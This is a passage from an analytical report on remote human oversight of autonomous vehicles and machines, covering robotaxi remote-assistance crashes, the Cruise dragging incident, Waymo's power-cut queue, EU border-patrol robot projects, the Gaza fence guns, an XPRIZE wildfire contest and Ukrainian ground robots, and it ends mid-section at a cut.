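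Tesla has told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, about five crashes that happened during remote driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes the other two.

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
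|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster in an alley | 1 mph |

With a round-trip delay of half a second, a car at 9 mph moves 2 metres before a correction takes effect, but a car at 1 mph moves only 22 centimetres. Delay could therefore have contributed to the first two crashes. It probably explains less of the last three, in which the operator had to judge a narrow gap or spot something in the grass from a camera image. Those three damaged only property. The speed limit reduces the damage from such mistakes but does not prevent them.

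Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This is bound to be true, because crash reports leave out successful interventions. Five crashes would be alarming in 50 interventions but a good record in 50,000, and Tesla has not published the total number of interventions.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) found no case of remote driving among more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. Neither company lets its staff drive the cars remotely in normal service, so neither could have had such a crash. A comparison with Tesla on this basis does not show how often bad advice from remote staff contributed to crashes while the software was driving.

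Even Waymo has built an exception for cars that stop in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A trained member of its American team can prompt the car to move off the lane at 2 mph with the steering held at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this only in training. Both companies evidently accept that leaving a car in a dangerous place can be worse than moving it under remote control.

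### A pedestrian under a Cruise taxi

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

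If the car sped up and slowed down at the same steady rate, it dragged the woman for about three and a half seconds. Even if an assistant had already been watching, had a stop button and reacted in 1.6 seconds, with a total delay of 0.3 seconds, the car would have dragged her more than 3 metres before it began to brake. A real assistant would first have had to open the request and work out from the cameras that someone was under the car.

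The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated the accident for Cruise, reported that the car contacted the remote assistance centre at the time of the collision and that a 14-second video followed about three minutes later, showing the impact but not the dragging. The remote staff could therefore learn that the car had hit someone, but they had no realistic chance of preventing it from moving again. By the time the video arrived, they could only help keep the car still and get emergency services to the scene.

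The software could have given the remote assistants a chance to intervene by keeping any car that might have hit a person where it was until someone had checked underneath. A slow human response would then do no further harm to the victim, though a car might block a lane after a harmless bump. Cruise later changed its software so that cars would stay still after certain collisions.

Waymo told Markey that a collision alert should reach its staff in about 100 milliseconds, but that the car is designed to pull over with or without their confirmation. Pulling over is usually sensible because it takes passengers out of the traffic. But the same manoeuvre further injured the woman in San Francisco, so its safety depends on whether the software can detect a trapped person.

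### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which vehicles take turns, but the software sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the reply.

Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had little trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for remote assistance rose far above normal and replies slowed. Cars waiting at junctions with no working signals added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or call them back.

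Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo knows of two cars that police, firefighters or other emergency workers moved.

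The total also includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. Most crossings went well. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a Waymo statement in TechYes' *Waymo explains Saturday’s self-driving shutdown in San Francisco*.

Passengers also had to wait for customer support. Fortune (2025) describes a rider in a stopped car who tried to reach support for about three minutes, then gave up and got out. Waymo tells passengers to stay seated when a car cannot continue, but they are less likely to do so if nobody answers their call.

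Averages would not have predicted this, because the main problem was that so many requests arrived together. If each of the 1,593 stops had needed one minute of an assistant's time, the total would have been about 27 hours of work, while seventy assistants can supply 770 hours between noon and 11 pm. The true workload was higher, because the count excludes requests that staff answered within two minutes.

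### How a queue outgrows its staff

Suppose that 1,500 cars, half of Waymo's February fleet, request help at the same moment, and that each of 70 assistants needs one minute per car. They can answer 70 requests a minute, so clearing the queue takes

1,500 / 70 ≈ 21 minutes

After two minutes, the 70 assistants will have answered 140 requests, and more than 90% of the cars will still be waiting. On an ordinary day, the same staff would seem more than enough. If each of the 3,000 cars needed one minute of help every two hours, only 25 assistants would be busy on average.

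This example assumes that each car requests help only once. In a power cut, a car may need help again at the next dark junction. If all 70 assistants served only the 829 cars in the affected area, they could answer each car about once every 12 minutes. If the software needed confirmation after every two minutes of driving, each car would spend about nine of every 12 minutes waiting for an assistant. The queue would not clear until the lights came back or somebody took cars off the road.

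Hiring enough people to prevent this would be expensive. Answering the 829 cars without a queue would take about 276 assistants, even if the requests were evenly spaced. If the cars requested help only after every 20 minutes of driving, about 40 would be enough. Waymo's remedies aim to reduce requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they make fewer requests, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase.

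These measures suit a kind of emergency Waymo has already experienced. LexisNexis' *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* reports concern about earthquakes and floods, which could confront the cars with many unfamiliar obstacles at once. An earthquake could also damage the mobile network, so the cars' requests might never reach an assistant. In such cases, each car's ability to get out of the way unaided matters more than the number of people on duty.

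### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

Faster replies from remote assistants do not help a car that has run out of power. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic and unplanned road closures after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge left Waymo cars stuck in San Francisco. Videos showed at least a dozen stopped in a line, and some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow, according to ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026). The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) puts the number of stalled cars in the dozens.

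The cars were caught in the jam and also contributed to it. Gazetteer SF calls them a key reason for the congestion in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge, where some blocked the road and others got stuck in a roundabout. Remote assistants could not recharge a flat battery, and a car without power could not follow any path they suggested. It had to be towed, and the tow truck might have to come through the same traffic.

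Unlike the Cruise accident, this failure developed slowly. Suppose a car has 10 kilowatt-hours left, and its computers and air conditioning use 2.5 kilowatts while it stands still. It can wait four hours before the battery is empty. A control centre that tracks its cars' charge therefore has plenty of warning, but most of the useful decisions come before the cars enter the jam. Staff could keep cars with low batteries away from the event, or send them to charge before the crowd leaves.

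A long power cut could leave cars waiting for answers from remote assistants while depots have no power to charge them. On the day of the December failure, Waymo began calling some cars back to their depot at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost electricity. Waiting uses energy that the cars may need to get off the road.

### How much do the cars depend on help?

Zoox and Waymo argue that remote assistants should advise the software rather than drive the vehicle, because a remote driver who sees an outdated image may steer into something. Software that receives late or wrong advice can check it against its own current sensor data and refuse it. Aurora adds that hackers can't take over remote control of a truck's steering and brakes if the truck is designed without it.

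Waymo also reports that over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. This record includes any help the cars received from remote assistants, so frequent requests for help would not by themselves make the cars dangerous. The figure is evidence for the safety of the software and assistants together under normal conditions, but much weaker evidence for their safety when the assistants cannot keep up with requests.

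Software does not always catch bad advice, however. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that remote assistants have a safety-critical job if their mistakes can contribute to a crash, even if they never drive the car themselves.

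Missy Cummings, the engineer who led the boredom experiments with simulated drones, objects to companies hiding their use of remote assistants. According to Futurism, Cummings told Wired that companies do this because openness would reveal "how not-capable these systems really are", and that people would see how far off truly autonomous vehicles are if they knew how often assistants stepped in.

Waymo's published figures don't show how often its cars receive remote help. Seventy people on duty around the clock work about 706,000 minutes a week, and the fleet drives more than 4 million miles (6.4 million kilometres) in that time. If the assistants are busy 70% of the time, they can give one minute of help for every 13 kilometres of driving. If each answer takes ten seconds, a car could receive one about every 2 kilometres. If the assistants are mostly idle, the cars may go hundreds of kilometres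 between answers.

In November 2023, Cruise told CNBC that its cars connected to remote assistance every four to five miles, a rare public figure. Waymo's staff could support even that rate if each connection took about half a minute. Waymo says that its requests per mile have fallen materially over time. That may well be true, but without a starting figure, outsiders cannot tell how much its cars still depend on remote assistance.

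Waymo reasonably objects to publishing the raw number of requests, because the software resolves most of them before anyone replies. A count of only the requests where the car waits for a reply would still matter. During the December power cut, cars stood still at dark junctions until an assistant confirmed that they could cross. They needed the advice to proceed, even though it was optional in principle.

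California already has a similar measure, which counts stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo released the count for the day of the power cut but claims confidentiality for the same data in its quarterly reports. It also cautions that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the help was necessary. Even an imperfect count, published with the longest waiting times, would show whether cars are left waiting for an answer only in emergencies or every evening at rush hour.

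## Machines sent out on an alarm: borders and wildfires

When a taxi has a problem, the vehicle itself alerts the remote assistant. On a guarded border or in a fire-prone forest, a fixed sensor usually sends the first alert, and the machine that will respond may be kilometres away. Operators at the control centre have to judge the alarm on very little information. If they delay, the intruder may be gone or the fire too big to put out by the time the machine arrives.

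### Five steps from alarm to action

The work divides into detection, confirmation, dispatch, arrival and action. Suppose a radar beside a border picks up something moving at night. An operator turns a camera towards it, sees two people walking and sends a patrol vehicle. When the vehicle reaches them, the operator uses its loudspeaker to tell them to stop.

In this example a person decides twice, once before the vehicle leaves and once before it acts. Approval before dispatch prevents wasted journeys but delays departure. If the vehicle leaves automatically and the operator approves only the action, the operator can use the travel time to think and sees the scene from closer up before deciding, but the vehicle makes many pointless trips. If neither step needs approval, the operator can only interrupt the vehicle.

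### Why most alarms are false

Sensors that can detect a person walking at night also pick up deer, farm workers and branches moving in the wind. Suppose the sensors on a stretch of border register 10,000 movements a day, of which two are illegal crossings. The software raises an alarm for 95% of crossings and for only 1% of harmless movements. The probability that an alarm is real is then

P(real | alarm) = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

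where s is the share of real events that trigger an alarm, f the share of harmless events that do, and p the share of all events that are real. With s at 0.95, f at 0.01 and p at 0.0002, the answer is 1.9%. The detector is wrong about only one harmless movement in a hundred, but there are almost 5,000 harmless movements for every crossing.

| Per day | Crossings | Harmless movements |
|---|---|---|
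| Movements registered | 2 | 9,998 |
| Alarms | 1.9 | 100 |
| Alarms approved by a careful operator | 1.7 | 5 |

The last row shows the result if the operator approves 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. The centre then sends out a machine six or seven times a day, compared with 102 times without the operator, and about a quarter of the trips are justified. A detector that caught every crossing would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 1.9% to 2%, while one that reacted to 0.1% of harmless movements would raise it to 16%.

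The operator receives an alarm every 14 minutes on average. At three minutes each, the alarms take up five hours a day. An operator who dismissed all of them without looking would be right 98% of the time, and more than half of all eight-hour shifts would contain no real alarm. Real alarms are easier to miss because they are so rare, and any vigilance decrement would add to this effect. If the detector still caught 95% of crossings but the operator came to approve only 70% of the real alarms, the centre would respond to 67% of crossings.

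Requiring two sensors to agree can reduce false alarms. If a radar and a camera erred independently at the rates above, they would jointly flag about one harmless movement a day and 90% of the crossings. Almost two-thirds of the joint alarms would be real. But a deer shows up as movement on radar and as heat on a thermal camera, so both sensors often make the same mistake, and the actual gain is smaller.

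Whether a centre should respond to an alarm that is probably false depends on what it sends. If the alarm has a 1.9% chance of being real, a trip is worthwhile when missing a crossing would be more than about 53 times as bad as making a needless trip. That could easily be true for a small drone that flies over and takes a picture, but such an alarm could not justify firing a gun. A centre can therefore let cheap, harmless machines investigate by themselves and still require an operator's approval for any step that could hurt somebody.

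### TALOS and the patrol without a fence

The European Union tested the whole sequence in TALOS, a research project on guarding its eastern land border with unmanned vehicles instead of fences and fixed towers. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, fourteen institutions from ten countries took part, and the EU paid €13 million of the nearly €20 million budget.

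The consortium built two tracked vehicles on the same chassis. The Observer carried a radar that could detect moving people and vehicles, and a day-and-night camera that could recognise a person more than a kilometre away. The Interceptor carried a microphone and a loudspeaker so an operator could question a suspect until a human patrol arrived. Because the Interceptor could approach the suspect, the Observer could stay in place and keep watching for others.

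A transportable shelter served as the command centre, with one console for a commander and one for an operator. Officers there planned the patrol routes. When a vehicle detected something, they received a notification, used the sensors to look at what it had found, and decided whether to intervene. If they chose to, they sent border guards to make the arrest and a vehicle to support them.

The officers had nearly all the powers of a control centre. They could watch the feeds, send a vehicle to a point and let it find its own way, or drive it with a steering wheel and pedals. The shelter also had an emergency stop. The operator could drive only one vehicle at a time. In an emergency, the onboard obstacle-avoidance software could override higher-level commands.

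One feature of the map shows what slow confirmation costs. If the sensors lost a suspect, the software drew a circle around the last known position, based on the person's last speed, to mark where they might now be. The area of that circle is

A = π(vt)²

where v is the speed and t the time since the last sighting. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second could be anywhere within 55 hectares after five minutes, and within more than 220 hectares after ten. Each doubling of the delay quadruples the area that the Interceptor has to search, so a few minutes of hesitation over an alarm can cost far more than a slow vehicle.

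### What the TALOS demonstrations tested

The consortium showed the system to border guards twice. EUobserver describes a demonstration in mid-April 2012 at a military training ground in Poland, in front of about a hundred people, including Polish ministers and officials from Frontex, the EU's border agency.

CORDIS calls the demonstrations successful and reports that one operator could supervise two vehicles. Its summary gives no response times and no numbers of detections, false alarms or missed intruders, so it is unclear whether the system met its aim of responding "within minutes". Two vehicles per operator is also a modest result, given that the designers considered minimal operator attention essential for covering large areas.

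The main radio link, a private WiMAX network, performed well and could carry up to four video channels. The backup used a commercial mobile network that was too busy with its ordinary customers to carry video. The engineers tested the backup only with status reports and commands, and recommended replacing it.

If the main link had failed in service, the officers might still have known where their vehicles were and been able to give them orders, but they could not have seen whether a smuggler or a deer had set off an alarm. Confirming an alarm takes far more data than dispatching a vehicle, so a weak link prevents confirmation first. The centre would then have had to choose between sending vehicles without knowing what had caused the alarms and ignoring them.

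A third link connected each vehicle to an escort vehicle, at most a few hundred metres away, whose crew could regain control or stop it. This was a sensible precaution for a trial, but the demonstrations therefore did not show what would happen if a vehicle lost its link with nobody nearby. The vehicles also relied on precise satellite positioning, and CORDIS lists navigation without it among the problems the project did not solve.

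The consortium simulated the drone and the sensor towers. Because it had only three communication points in the field, it studied the planned mesh network mainly in theory. The project ended with a prototype, and the partners admitted that the complete system might be too complex for some border guards. They planned to reuse parts of it, such as the mapping software.

CORDIS also states that the vehicles posed no risk to life because they only observed and detected. This claim is fair for the demonstrations but less so for the concept, in which an Interceptor drives up to a frightened person, possibly in the dark. Even an unarmed tracked vehicle can run somebody over, and whenever the operator was busy with the other vehicle, the Interceptor would have depended on its front laser scanner to avoid doing so.

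### ROBORDER

A later EU project, ROBORDER, ran from May 2017 to August 2021 and cost €8.9 million. It extended the idea to robots in the air, on land, on the sea and under water, working alone or in swarms. CORDIS's *Intelligent robots for border protection* describes how border radars and sensors on the robots would send data to a command unit that gives operators a quick overview and supports their decisions.

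It is less clear which decisions the operators would make. *ROBORDER*, an analysis by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, quotes a project document in which operators "contribute only for inspection and supervision purposes". The phrase could mean that a person approves every dispatch or watches while the software sends the robots.

The partners tested the system in Portugal, Bulgaria, Italy and Greece. In one scenario, ten people crossed on foot and split into two groups of five, so a single alarm led to two targets and a lone interceptor could follow the wrong group. Another involved jamming the robots' communications and feeding them false satellite positions. These were good choices because smugglers can be expected to use such tactics.

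ROBORDER reported that its tests met all expectations, but when AlgorithmWatch requested the details, the EU released a document with the entire test section blacked out. Outsiders can't tell how many of the ten walkers the system found or how well it worked under jamming. An internal business plan described the outcome as a prototype that was not ready for the market. Greece's migration ministry has since used ROBORDER's results in another project, REACTION, but the research centre that coordinated ROBORDER did not tell AlgorithmWatch which results.

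### The guns on the Gaza fence

Israel went much further than either project and put remotely fired machine guns in small armoured turrets along its fence with Gaza. The manufacturer, Rafael, sold the system as Sentry Tech, and Israeli soldiers called it "See-Shoot". Operators, mostly young women doing their military service, watched the border on screens in control rooms and could fire once a commander approved it.

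Because the guns were already in place, they could fire within seconds of confirmation. A patrol vehicle would have taken minutes to drive closer, sending back a better picture as it approached. With the guns, only the operator's judgement of a distant figure on a screen and the commander's approval protected a farmer who had come too near the fence.

On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas and allied groups attacked the system. The New York Times reported three days later, citing Israeli security officials, that drones had struck the mobile-phone masts that carried signals to and from the cameras, sensors and guns. Soldiers in the control rooms could then neither receive alarms nor watch as attackers broke through the fence. Videos released by Hamas show drones dropping explosives on the equipment along the fence.

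The attack therefore disabled detection, confirmation and action together. The cameras, alarms and guns all depended on the same masts, so they were not separate layers of defence. Suppose a stretch of fence has 20 gun posts, each with a 5% chance of being out of order. If they fail independently, the chance that all 20 fail at once is practically zero. If they also share a mast with a 1% chance of failure, the chance of losing them all is at least 1%, and adding another 20 guns to the same mast would not bring it below 1%. That 1% covers only accidental failure, and the risk is higher in an attack because an attacker who knows about the mast will aim at it.

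The operators had few options left. Those who still had a picture could report what they saw by radio, and survivors have described doing so while their cameras went dark one after another. A gun with a working link could still fire, but only at people within its range, and attackers were coming through the fence in dozens of places. Only soldiers on the spot could repair a mast or close a gap, and according to The New York Times, commanders had felt able to station fewer of them at the border because they trusted the remote system.

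Attackers also overran the base at Nahal Oz, close to the fence, and set fire to its command centre with people inside. The Israeli army's inquiry into the battle, published in 2025, found that 53 soldiers were killed there and ten taken hostage. Many of them were the lookouts who had watched the screens. The army's wider inquiry found that the division responsible for the Gaza border could not function for hours, so the people who should have sent reinforcements lacked information and a working headquarters.

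A second control room far from the fence, on a different network, would have removed one of these shared weaknesses. The centre could also treat the sudden loss of many cameras as an alarm and send help without waiting for a picture to confirm it. This policy would sometimes send soldiers out for a power cut. It would also need troops near enough to respond and a radio that did not use the same masts.

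### A contest to put out a fire in ten minutes

A wildfire grows while people discuss how to respond. In 2023 the XPRIZE Foundation, which offers large cash prizes for solving technical problems, launched an $11 million wildfire contest focused on speed. One of its two tracks was for satellites that detect fires. In the other, teams had to find a fire and put it out with no human intervention.

The XPRIZE finals took place near Nenana, Alaska, in June 2026. A system had to detect a high-risk fire anywhere in 1,000 square kilometres and suppress it completely within ten minutes of ignition, without disturbing decoy fires nearby (XPRIZE, 2026). Each team had to watch the area for eight hours, during which the organisers could light up to three fires (XPRIZE, *Finals Testing Recap*, 2026).

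The organisers have given different starting points for the ten minutes, and the choice matters a great deal. An early XPRIZE proposal would have started the clock when the fire was moving or had reached two metres across. The launch announcement on Business Wire allowed ten minutes from detection, so a slow detector would not have been at a disadvantage. The area may also have shrunk, since the University of Bristol's *Bristol robotics experts reach global $5M XPRIZE Wildfire finals in Alaska*, about a team that includes its own researchers, gives it as 700 square kilometres.

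In *How to win an XPRIZE*, a report from the finals, the journalist Mouallem writes that the decoys were barbecues or campfires. University of Alaska volunteers lit them and stood by to put out any fire the machines missed. People kept the test safe but were not supposed to help a system decide which fire to attack.

### How much time is left to confirm a fire

A fire service might want a person to check each alarm before a drone drops anything. The time available for this is

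t_confirm = 10 − t_detect − t_launch − t_flight − t_suppress

with everything in minutes. Suppose the sensors need three minutes to notice the fire, the drone half a minute to take off and one minute to put the fire out. That leaves five and a half minutes for the flight and the decision together.

Flight time depends on how many bases the drones have. In a square of 1,000 square kilometres, 31.6 kilometres on each side, the average fire is 12 kilometres from a single base in the middle and the farthest is more than 22. The table assumes that drones fly at 90 km/h, bases are spread evenly and fires are equally likely everywhere.

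| Drone bases | Average flight | Longest flight | Left to confirm, average flight | Left to confirm, longest flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 min | 14.9 min | None | None |
| 4 | 4.0 min | 7.5 min | 1.5 min | None |
| 9 | 2.7 min | 5.0 min | 2.8 min | 0.5 min |
| 16 | 2.0 min | 3.7 min | 3.5 min | 1.8 min |

With one base, the drone would usually be late even if nobody checked the alarm first. Reducing the area to 700 square kilometres would still leave the farthest fire more than 12 minutes away. With nine bases, an operator would have nearly three minutes to check the alarm for an average fire, but only 30 seconds for the most distant ones. If the operator first spent two minutes on another alarm, those distant fires would burn past the limit before the operator had looked at them.

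Sending one drone to look and another to extinguish makes the schedule even tighter. If the second leaves only after the first has reported, two average flights from nine bases take 5.4 minutes, which leaves almost no time for the decision. The drones could instead leave together, with the operator approving the drop rather than the departure. From nine bases, they would reach an average fire after about 6.2 minutes. The drop must begin by the ninth minute, so the operator would have 2.8 minutes to study the fire. That is no more time than before, but the close-up view would be far better.

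Three minutes for detection may also be optimistic. One finalist, the German company Dryad Networks, used 170 sensors that detect gases from a smouldering fire. Spread evenly over 1,000 square kilometres, they would stand 2.4 kilometres apart. In a wind of 3 metres per second, gas blowing straight to the nearest sensor would take about five minutes on average, and nearly ten from the worst spot. A team can detect fires sooner by placing sensors close together where fires are likely, but then it has fewer for everywhere else.

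Cameras can detect smoke from much farther away but locate the fire less accurately. A single camera gives only a direction, and an error of one degree at 10 kilometres shifts the estimated position by 175 metres. AURA Foresight, a British-Australian team, first estimated where the camera's line of sight met the ground, then refined the position with a second camera. A small drone with a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder then flew out to check whether the fire was a decoy.

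### What happened in Alaska

No team won the grand prize. Mouallem reports that five teams had qualified for the final, but three competed after withdrawals and a late replacement. XPRIZE gave them smaller awards for parts of the task.

| Team | First detection | Confirmation | Suppression | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Infrared sensors on a tower, and aircraft | Thermal cameras on aircraft | Balls of fire retardant | $1.2 million, plus $1 million for accurate detection |
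| Dryad Networks | Gas sensors | Drone with an infrared camera | Drone carrying water | $800,000 |
| AURA Foresight | Cameras on raised platforms | Drone with a thermal camera | Drones with a balloon-based payload | $500,000 |

Anduril, an American defence company and the best known of the three, failed to detect either of its first two fires. With less than two hours of its trial left, the judges let it withdraw, show only its suppression drones or try once more, and it chose to try again. The company later won the $1 million bonus for its "rapid and precise" detector, which is hard to reconcile with the two missed fires. In its announcement, XPRIZE gave no detection rate for any team that would explain the decision.

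Dryad probably came closest to showing the whole sequence. Dryad Networks' *Dryad Wins International XPRIZE Wildfire Award for Autonomous Wildfire Detection and Suppression* (2026) says that its system detected and verified the target fire in 12 minutes or less, ignored the decoys and hit the fire with suppressant. Even the company's own account of its success suggests that detection and verification could use up the full ten minutes before the suppression drone acted. XPRIZE credited AURA with detecting a fire within ten minutes, but its announcement mentions no successful suppression by that team.

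Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence, because a detector that finds only 37% of fires has a 5% chance of finding three out of three. The test was also far too short to measure false alarms. If 1,000 square kilometres contained 50 campfires, chimneys and dust clouds on a summer day, and the system mistook 2% of them for wildfires, it would raise one false alarm a day on average and might well raise none in an eight-hour trial. Over a 100-day season in which it detected nine of ten real fires, more than 90% of its alarms would be false.

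Those alarms do little harm if they only send a camera drone to look. But Dryad's suppression drone can carry up to 100 litres of water, and 100 kilograms of water falling on a campfire could injure the people sitting round it. The company intends both drones to operate with no person in the loop, with pilot projects planned for 2027 and sales for 2028. It could keep most of the speed by launching both drones automatically and asking an operator only to check whether anybody is under the suppression drone before it releases its water.

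The drone also needs a rule for when the operator doesn't answer or the link fails. If it drops the water anyway, no operator has checked that the drop is safe, but if it waits, the fire keeps growing. A thermal camera could help by letting the drone proceed over empty forest and hold back when it detects people, provided it can tell a person from the heat of the fire.

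## Ukraine's ground robots and robotic strike forces

Russian forces constantly try to break the links to Ukraine's ground robots and kill their operators, whereas the attack that cut off the guns on the Gaza fence lasted a day. Even so, the Ukrainian army sends out about a thousand ground robots a day. They completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to Defence Ministry figures in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026).

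Most of these missions involve no fighting. Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, about 95% of the robots' tasks are supply runs or evacuations and only 2% are combat. If the combat share were the same across the army, October's total would include about 630 combat missions.

Units log each successful mission in Delta, the army's digital battle map, and earn points they can exchange for equipment. This gives them a reason to record every success, but a count of successes cannot show how often missions fail. Official counts of enemy losses are even less reliable. Vivdych (2026) points out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff's tally since 2022 was only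 3,213 on 23 November.

Claims about evacuation vary even more. An officer told Kyiv Post that robots evacuate about 80% of one brigade's wounded. Soldiers from another unit said robots perform no more than 0.3% of all medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). The lower figure may count every ambulance journey behind the front as an evacuation. Either way, the best-equipped brigades are a poor guide to the army as a whole.

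### How a crew runs a mission

The journalist David Kirichenko followed a ground robot's night supply run near Kharkiv for CEPA, a think tank. Soldiers of the 92nd Assault Brigade took the robot towards the front with a van and trailer. One soldier then drove it by remote control while another navigated. Russian jamming often disrupts GPS, so crews navigate by trees, towers and roads seen from a small drone nearby. The robot reached the front in less than an hour. Soldiers came out of a dugout to collect the supplies, and the robot drove back.

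The drone makes up for the robot's low camera, which shows little of the ground ahead. The drone's operator has to stay in frequent contact with the robot's driver, the analyst John Hardie explains in Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026). Delta lets commanders plan and track ground and aerial missions on one map. According to Kyiv Post, evacuating one casualty also involves front-line troops, medics and ambulances, and typically requires half a dozen or more parts of the brigade to coordinate.

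Crews choose between several kinds of link, and none works everywhere. The table combines details from CEPA, Bidochko and RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026).

| Link | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Radio, including networks of relays | Typically reaches about 7 km, or 30 km with a relay aircraft | Jamming and terrain interrupt it |
| Starlink satellite internet | Works at any distance from the operator | Trees and jamming weaken it, and it often cannot carry continuous video |
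| Fibre-optic cable | Immune to jamming | Limits the robot's range, and explosions or rough ground can cut it |

The robot on the Kharkiv supply run had 16 connection points and could switch automatically to whichever worked best. Units that rely on Starlink alone depend on a single company. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) reports that Starlink blocked the Russian army's use of its terminals in February 2026. The decision favoured Ukraine, but it showed that a supplier can disconnect an army's machines.

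### Eighty minutes each way

Supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through ground that enemy drones watch, and the robots typically travel at no more than 15 km/h. At that speed, a 20-kilometre route takes 80 minutes each way. Most of the professional remote drivers in the survey by Hardin and colleagues preferred sessions of about an hour, and their vehicles were not under attack.

If a driver, a navigator and a drone pilot all stay with the robot for the round trip, they spend a combined eight hours on it, or one working shift. A thousand such missions a day would take a thousand shifts, not counting the people who plan the routes and load and repair the robots. Many routes are shorter, but trips can also take far longer than they would at top speed.

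| Trip | Distance | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest usual route at top speed | 20 km | 1 h 20 min | 15 km/h |
| Evacuation near Pokrovsk, March 2026 | about 24 km, there and back | 12 h | 2 km/h |
| Evacuation with Starlink as the only link | 1.7 km | 2 h 30 min | 0.7 km/h |

The company commander who navigated said the connection dropped about every five metres on the third trip. That would mean some 340 interruptions. The dropouts forced the crew to move the robot and wait, with a wounded soldier on board, whereas the operators in Ferrell's experiments had chosen to work that way.

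Operators can struggle to drive a robot by camera even when the picture is steady. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine bomb-disposal technician, writes for the Modern War Institute about spending nearly 40 minutes inching a robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan. The robot had four cameras, but none gave a clear view from above of what its tracks were about to hit. Every few metres, Rivero stopped, switched between the cameras and tried to work out the shape of the ground.

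In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), Ukrainian officers say that a ground mission is much harder than a flight because there are many more obstacles, and that a good drone pilot can't simply switch to ground robots. Recruits from civilian life may need up to six weeks of training.

### The assault near Lyptsi

In December 2024 the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, using only aerial drones and ground robots. Some ground robots carried machine guns and others carried explosives. The most detailed account, the Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), relies on interviews with the brigade's officers.

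People made the main decisions. The brigade's commander ordered the attack, and the staff chose the routes, checkpoints and communication channels and rehearsed the attack three times. Each machine had its own pilot, and the pilots followed the battle from different places on a shared video feed. Fewer than 100 soldiers took part and launched about 30 drones, so each machine needed up to three people. The attack lasted an hour or two.

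Much of the oversight took place before the robots moved. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault*, a staff officer says that planners mapped exact routes from detailed aerial images. They updated the maps almost daily because a single rainstorm could change the ground dramatically. One or two of the ground robots still got stuck in mud, but the brigade reports losing none to Russian fire.

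It is less clear what the machines did by themselves. The Kyiv Independent article says that the brigade used no swarm technology. *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* (Boyer, 2025), an analysis for the US Army, lists artificial intelligence for targeting among the brigade's preparations. However, its source for this is a general study of Ukrainian military technology, not an account of the attack, so it is weak evidence that any robot aimed by itself.

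The accounts also differ on basic facts. Boyer says there were more than 50 machines and that planning began in July, while the officers spoke of about 30 drones and a request to organise the attack within a week. Nearly all the details come from the brigade. According to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*, The Wall Street Journal watched footage supplied by Ukraine that showed a Russian drone narrowly missing a ground robot, which then fired its machine gun towards the Russian line.

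Infantry moved in as soon as the robots had finished, and Ukrainian troops still held the position two months later. The robots spared soldiers the most dangerous part of the assault but could not occupy the position themselves. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, likewise argues that armies still need soldiers to clear and hold ground, for instance when small enemy groups slip into a town.

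### A machine gun at a crossroads

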